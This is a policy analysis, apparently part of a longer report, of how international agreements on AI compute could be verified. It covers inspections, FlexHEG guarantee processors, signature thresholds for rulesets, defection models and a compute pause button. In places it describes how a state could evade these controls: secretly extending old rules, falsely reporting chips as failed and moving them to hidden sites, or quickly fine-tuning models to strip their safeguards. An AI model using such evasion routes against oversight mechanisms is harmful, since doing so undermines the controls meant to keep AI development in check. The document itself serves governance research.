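Some governments find on-site inspections harder to accept than any signed report. Soviet objections to them held up arms control for years, and the first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. Later treaties allowed inspectors, and New START, the last of them, provided for 18 inspections a year. Baker takes this as evidence that states will accept inspectors near their secrets if the subject is important enough, but acknowledges that AI may not yet be that important to them.

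Negotiators can limit what inspectors learn. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see what the chips are doing instead, although nobody has yet demonstrated a reliable way to do this. Letting inspectors see only randomly chosen racks, under escort, is simpler and would be enough to check an inventory.

IAPS also proposes having owners send chips to inspectors, who would then not need to enter the data centre. BIS would select chips at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so a few extra removals would be a small burden. But recalling 300 chips from a site with 20,000 would mean removing 1.5 per cent, more than three times that annual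 rate. A defence ministry might also refuse to hand its hardware to a foreign embassy, even for a day.

Frequent repairs would make seals difficult to use in data centres, a problem nuclear inspectors seldom face. A sealed container of used fuel can stay shut for years, but a site with 100,000 chips would replace more than one a day at the same failure rate. If inspectors sealed the racks, technicians would have to break a seal for each repair or leave the faulty chip in place until the next visit. Cameras on the doors restrict operators much less, because technicians can work freely inside as long as every chip that enters or leaves is recorded.

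A state can also refuse entry. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that an agreement should treat refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the state has something to hide, as governments do in nuclear cases. Other parties could then respond without first proving what was happening inside the building, but the chips would keep running while they decided what to do.

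## Rules enforced by several states together: the FlexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move part of the inspectors' work into the hardware. A small second processor beside each AI chip could prove to outsiders that the owner had followed a rule, or block computations that broke it. Several states could write the rules together, so that no single government controlled the chips.

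David Dalrymple, a researcher also known as davidad, devised the FlexHEG concept. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) describes an early version in which several parties renew the rules by periodic broadcast. Dalrymple wanted chips to enforce every rule on their own, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. In a later study for ARIA, a British government research funder, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably could not achieve this. A chip cannot check compliance with many of the rules governments care about, and nobody should trust an untested device enough to do without inspections. They also warned that states might see binding international rules as violating their sovereignty.

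### Inside the device

The second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can read all the data and instructions that pass in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to break in, the enclosure erases the device's secret keys and, in some versions, blows thousands of tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

Suppose two governments agree that no model may take more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. FlexHEG devices would verify this in four steps:

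1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip contributes to a piece of the model and attaches a signed record, called a receipt, to the result.
2. When chips exchange results, the processors add up the receipts, so the running total travels with the model.
3. At the end, the processors sign a statement that the model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement reveals neither the exact total nor the model's design.
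4. The owner supplies similar receipts for everything else the chips did, including the time they stood idle.

The last step fills a gap in Nvidia's attestation. If the receipts account for a site's whole capacity, none is left for a secret training run. At the effective speed assumed earlier, an owner of 100,000 chips whose receipts covered 95 per cent of their capacity would need 20 months to complete a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the remaining 5 per cent.

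Rules are harder to enforce when they cover things that can't easily be counted. A guarantee processor cannot distinguish someone searching for software flaws to repair them from someone searching for flaws to exploit. A developer could also train several models that each stay under the limit and combine them into one larger system, although Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single model of the same size.

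A foreign government would also have to trust the device, so Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source. If two states trust each other too little for an open design to be enough, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed.

In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) sets two further requirements that would protect owners. The rules for stopping a computation must be public, so that no authority has a secret off-switch. The device must also work at a site where data can enter but not leave. A military data centre could receive signed rules from a satellite through a one-way link, whereas Petrie's embedded off-switches require the data centre to send data out at every renewal.

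### Agreements that verify and agreements that block

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of treaty that states could build on these devices. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only produce evidence, and governments respond to violations themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices also block forbidden work.

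| | Verification-based | Ruleset-based |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when an owner starts a forbidden training run | The run continues, but the owner cannot show a clean record | The device blocks the run |
| Who decides on the response | Other governments, after the violation | The states that signed the rules, in advance |
| What outsiders learn | Whatever the owner agrees to prove | Possibly very little |
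| What happens if the owner stops cooperating | The chips keep working and other states may retaliate | The chips lock, or allow only basic work, once their rules expire |

Verification and enforcement also need different enclosures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering afterwards. A device that enforces rules must disable the chip before an attacker can bypass them. Such a device is harder to build, and a false alarm could make it destroy an expensive chip.

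A ruleset's main attraction is that it lasts. A new president or party leader could not abandon it overnight, because no state could rewrite the rules on its own chips. A state with its own chip factories could still leave gradually by making chips without the device, but other states would have time to react. The drawback is that a government could not lift the rules on its own territory in an emergency.

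Binding commitments are a middle course in which an owner would choose a rule and lock its own chips into it for a fixed period, and others could verify that it had done so. Two rivals might each commit for six months and promise to renew a month before the commitment expired. If one did not renew on time, the other would have a month's warning. Governments would probably accept binding commitments more readily than a common ruleset, because neither side could shut down the other's chips.

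FlexHEG could also give some states more independence than they have now. A US developer could release a model to European devices that would run it but prevent anyone from copying the weights or removing the safeguards. Dalrymple describes versions in which the developer could not withdraw this access later, as do Petrie and colleagues. With such a version, Europe would have kept Fable 5 through the June order, and Anthropic would not have had to trust European operators to protect the weights. However, as with any copy held abroad, nobody in the United States could have switched it off in an emergency.

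### Three states and a signature

Aarne and Petrie propose a procedure for changing a ruleset. At the factory, each guarantee processor receives the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs. All of them must sign any new version of the rules. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and the device then locks unless its owner has installed a newer one. A smaller number of approvers can extend the current version if the full group cannot agree on a new one.

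Suppose the approvers are the United States, China and the European Union, and the current rules limit training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. If the European Union proposes a limit of 10²⁵ and China refuses to sign, the old limit stays in force. China can block stricter rules but can do nothing more, as long as the others can extend the current version without it. If extensions also needed all three signatures, China could let the rules expire and lock every FlexHEG chip in the world. It could demand major concessions in return for its signature, especially if it had secretly found a way to bypass the device on its own chips.

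If an extension needs two of the three signatures, China cannot block it alone, but two approvers together can. The United States and the European Union could refuse to extend the rules until China made a concession. Their own chips would lock too, so the threat would be most believable if they had other chips to use. They still could not write new rules against China. If two votes out of three were enough to change the rules, they could, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly by Chinese companies. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto over rule changes.

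Requiring only one signature for an extension would prevent this kind of blackmail but make cheating easy. After all three agreed to the lower limit, the United States could secretly extend the old version and load it in a few of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

| Signatures needed for an extension | States that must refuse in order to lock all chips | States that must collude to keep old rules secretly |
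|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 (so nobody is deceived) |

The numbers in the last two columns always add up to four, one more than the number of approvers, so changing the number of required signatures to make blackmail harder also makes cheating easier. Requiring two signatures looks like the best choice for a group of three. With five approvers and three required signatures, blackmail and cheating would each take three states, but five governments would agree on new rules more slowly, and the one least worried about AI could still veto them.

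Other safeguards could make secret extensions harder. Chips could attest to the version they are running, although a state could claim that some chips were lost and so could not report. Each approver's signing key could be kept inside a FlexHEG device that numbers every signature and cannot sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to future research.

New rules would also take effect slowly. An owner could keep using the old version until it expired, up to three months later, long enough for a large training run. To let states respond to emergencies, Dalrymple wants them to be able to change the rules by broadcast about every ten minutes. But an owner could block a broadcast, so chips would have to halt whenever one failed to arrive. A broken antenna could then stop a data centre within minutes.

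A baseline of permitted work, similar to the "bill of rights" for unlicensed chips, would make expiry less damaging. Hospitals and businesses could keep running approved models while governments argued, and only research and large training runs would stop. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept even this limited stoppage for long. They also consider a baseline too hard to build into early devices.

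### Would a government gain by breaking the agreement?

Critics of AI treaties argue that each side would be tempted to cheat and win the race. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple model of two rival blocs. If both keep the agreement, each gets a value of 1. If one breaks it, the other soon finds out and abandons it too, and the race resumes. The race ends in a catastrophe for both or in victory for one, and both catastrophe and defeat are worth 0. Neither side gains by breaking the agreement first as long as

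value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance that the first to break it wins < 1

In their summary, Aarne and Petrie conclude that the agreement could hold if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperation, the first to defect has a 75 per cent chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. With exactly those numbers, it narrowly fails:

1.5 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 1.0125

The difference is due to rounding. The agreement holds as long as the chance of winning is no higher than 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.90), or about 74 per cent, the figure in the appendix. It also holds at 75 per cent if the risk of catastrophe rises to 11.1 per cent.

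The value they give to defeat does not close the gap. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so defeat should be worth more than 0. But that makes the race less frightening and defection more attractive:

| Value of losing the race | Value of defecting in the 75% case | Highest chance of winning at which the agreement holds | Risk of catastrophe needed in the 75% case |
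|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 74% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 70% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 61% | 20% |

The text also contains two slips. The summary describes winning as worth "at least" 1.5 times cooperation, but the argument requires "at most". The appendix states that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ the value of winning, but the formula gives 1 − (1 ÷ the value of winning). When winning is worth 1.5 times cooperation, the threshold is 33 per cent, not 67.

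The result depends much more on how governments value victory than on these corrections. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation, the agreement holds only while the first defector's chance of winning is below 56 per cent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a related model in which the costs of winning can exceed the benefits. If they do, winning is worth less than cooperation in Aarne and Petrie's terms, and no government has a reason to defect.

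Whether a state defects also depends on how likely its leaders believe a catastrophe to be. Aarne and Petrie support their figure of 10 per cent partly with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They argue that the risk would be higher without international coordination. A president who put the risk at 2 per cent would be tempted to defect at a 69 per cent chance of winning. Persuading governments that the danger is real may therefore help a treaty as much as better hardware would.

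The same formula applies to a country's decision to join the agreement. A country whose lead gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning would stay out if it put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, because racing would be worth 1.08 times as much to it as the agreement. To persuade it to join, its rival could offer trade or other concessions that made the agreement at least 8 per cent more valuable to it.

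### Why verification may be more stable than automatic rules

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would often be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules, even though it is easier to break. If the devices reveal a violation quickly, the other side can resume its own programme at once, so the first defector gains little. In the headline case, defection with a 50 per cent chance of winning is worth only 0.68.

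Under a ruleset, a state might find a flaw that unlocked all its chips while its rival's stayed locked. The locks meant to make the agreement last would then restrain only the state that had kept it. That state would have to break into its own devices to respond, and the cheater could veto any update that repaired the flaw or lifted the rules. If this raised the cheater's chance of winning to 80 per cent, defection would be worth 1.08.

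This is a good argument against giving every approver a veto over emergency repairs, and a reason for states to keep some means of leaving. It is weaker as a general case for verification, because it assumes that the other side sees the violation. A government could falsely report some of its chips as lost or broken and move them to a secret site, which Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem. Some chips really do go missing, so the government could deny wrongdoing.

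By a rough calculation, a state with 5 million chips would have about 22,500 failures a year at the failure rate mentioned earlier, 0.45 per cent. If it reported twice as many failures and secretly kept the 22,500 chips that still worked, those chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about 129 days. The reported failure rate of 0.9 per cent might not look suspicious. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, which would expose false reports of failure but not false reports of chips lost at sea.

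Automatic rules work better here because a chip with an intact device would still block a forbidden run at the secret site. Adding expiring licences to a verification-based agreement could provide part of this benefit. If a chip went missing, the authorities would stop renewing its licence and prove to other states that they had stopped. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that a licence was never issued than to prove that one was.

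A verification-based agreement leaves all the chips unrestricted, so its collapse could start a sudden race to use the methods it had prohibited. In the formula, a more dangerous race makes defection less attractive and the agreement more stable. But if a government misjudged the danger and defected anyway, the consequences would be worse than under a ruleset that kept working for a time afterwards.

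### Months to respond, or hours

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. Quick detection would not deter such a state, so chips would have to block the violation themselves. They argue that with near-real-time verification, the state would have to do this within hours, which they did not find especially plausible in April 2025.

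*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause the development of more capable AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. One country starts six months behind and could secretly resume work. If it did so on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have far more computing power.

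As this period shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years. On these numbers, a pause that long would require much cheaper monitoring or some other safeguard.

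Gan chose the payoffs and costs to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. In the main example, enough monitoring for even a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation within the first 12-month period costs slightly more than each country is willing to pay. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself, although in the same model a leader that waited out a three-year pause while its rival cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field.

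The growth of computing power in 2026 therefore weakens Aarne and Petrie's conclusion but does not overturn it for large training runs. A rival who learned of a secret programme within a day would still have months to respond, even late in Gan's pause. The model also strengthens the case for using FlexHEG for verification, because automatic reporting by devices could be much cheaper than frequent visits.

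The exception is more serious for models that already exist. Fine-tuning can take only hours on a large cluster, so verification would be too slow to stop a state from removing a model's safeguards or adapting it for cyberattacks. The state could finish before officials finished discussing the first alert. It is uncertain whether this could give the state a decisive advantage, but the short computing time no longer rules it out. A rule in the chip might prevent such fine-tuning if it covered changes to powerful models, but a guarantee processor could not easily distinguish a dangerous change from an ordinary one.

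States could therefore verify most computing and reserve automatic blocking for a few actions that are dangerous, quick and easy for a device to recognise, such as moving the weights of the most powerful models to chips without FlexHEG. A mistake in such a narrow rule would also disrupt fewer honest operators.

### Would automatic rules replace inspectors?

If chips enforced the rules themselves, states could in theory sell them freely and stop tracking them. Wherever a smuggled chip was, it would still block a forbidden training run, so nobody would need to know who owned it. Aarne and Petrie think a mature system might leave most AI chips untracked and uninspected.

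But they also say that states could do without a registry only if the enclosures withstood every attack, the devices blocked every violation, and chips without FlexHEG posed no threat. They consider it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold when states first relied on the system. Inspectors would still need to know where the chips were so that they could check them for tampering.

The most immediate obstacle is that none of the advanced AI chips already in use would obey a new ruleset without an added device. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located the buildings that hold just 15 per cent of these chips. Aarne and Petrie expect a census based on manufacturers' records to find most of the rest, because a few large companies own them. Even so, an agreement on automatic rules would at first require more tracking and inspection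 than exists today, and this burden would fall only as old chips wore out.

Some of the inspection would move from data centres to factories. A hidden flaw in the guarantee processors could undermine the whole agreement, so Aarne and Petrie want representatives of each major bloc on site during production. Testers would also closely examine about one in every thousand finished devices. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the testers would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one, rising to 95 per cent for 3,000 devices.

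This would be an improvement for states that buy chips, because foreign inspectors would visit their data centres less often and a few factories abroad more often. But states that make chips, such as the United States, would have to admit inspectors from rival states to some of their most valuable industrial sites.

### The global pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving an authority more direct power through a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits on chip production, a worldwide registry, identity checks for buyers and restrictions built into the hardware. A national regulator or treaty body would set a quota of operations for each chip, and owners would need a new licence once they had used it up. The authority could approve renewals automatically in normal times, but refuse them if it decided that AI development had become too dangerous.

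The approvers of a FlexHEG ruleset agree in advance on prohibitions that apply equally to every chip owner, whereas the authority controlling the pause button could judge each case. That authority could respond to unforeseen dangers, but it could also refuse one country's licences for political reasons. The pause-button proposal does not specify how member states would vote on a pause or how an owner could appeal.

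FlexHEG can also contain a pause button, whether or not its designers intend one. If extending the rules takes two signatures out of three, any two approvers can stop every chip that has no baseline of permitted work by declining to sign. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, since AI development would then continue only with the consent of all the major powers. Those powers should decide openly how many of them it takes to call a halt, because any signature rule sets that number even if nobody discusses it.

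Neither version would act instantly, because chips could keep working until their current licences or rules ran out. The simplest licences would stop every kind of work. FlexHEG devices could stop large training runs while letting other work continue, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expect them to need several years of research.

Four of the eight proposed treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches, and four would require an authority's approval before certain training runs, so the pause button is not an extreme outlier among such proposals.

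### What exists so far

Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that measures an AI chip's power use from outside, and companies such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are using existing security features to record how a model was trained. Researchers have also used confidential computing to test a model without showing the testers its weights or showing its developer the tests. These projects demonstrate parts of the verification system, but none provides an enclosure that could withstand tampering by a government that has the chip.

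Ansari says FlexHEG still needs research and development, and lists it among four mechanisms that most deserve early investment. The 2025 study set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished building the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a manufacturer would need one to four years to build the device into all leading chip designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, FlexHEG chips would displace the older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

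Adding devices to existing chips could be quicker. One option is a replacement network card that would connect a chip to the rest of its cluster and also act as the guarantee processor. Outside companies might be able to do this with little help from Nvidia, but an owner could separate an added part from the chip more easily than one built into it.

No binding international agreement limits the computing power used to train AI, so verification devices have no common rules to check or enforce. States could start on the hardware before settling those rules, because such devices can serve many different agreements. Rulesets would take longer, because governments must first agree on who approves them and the factory must then install the approvers' keys.
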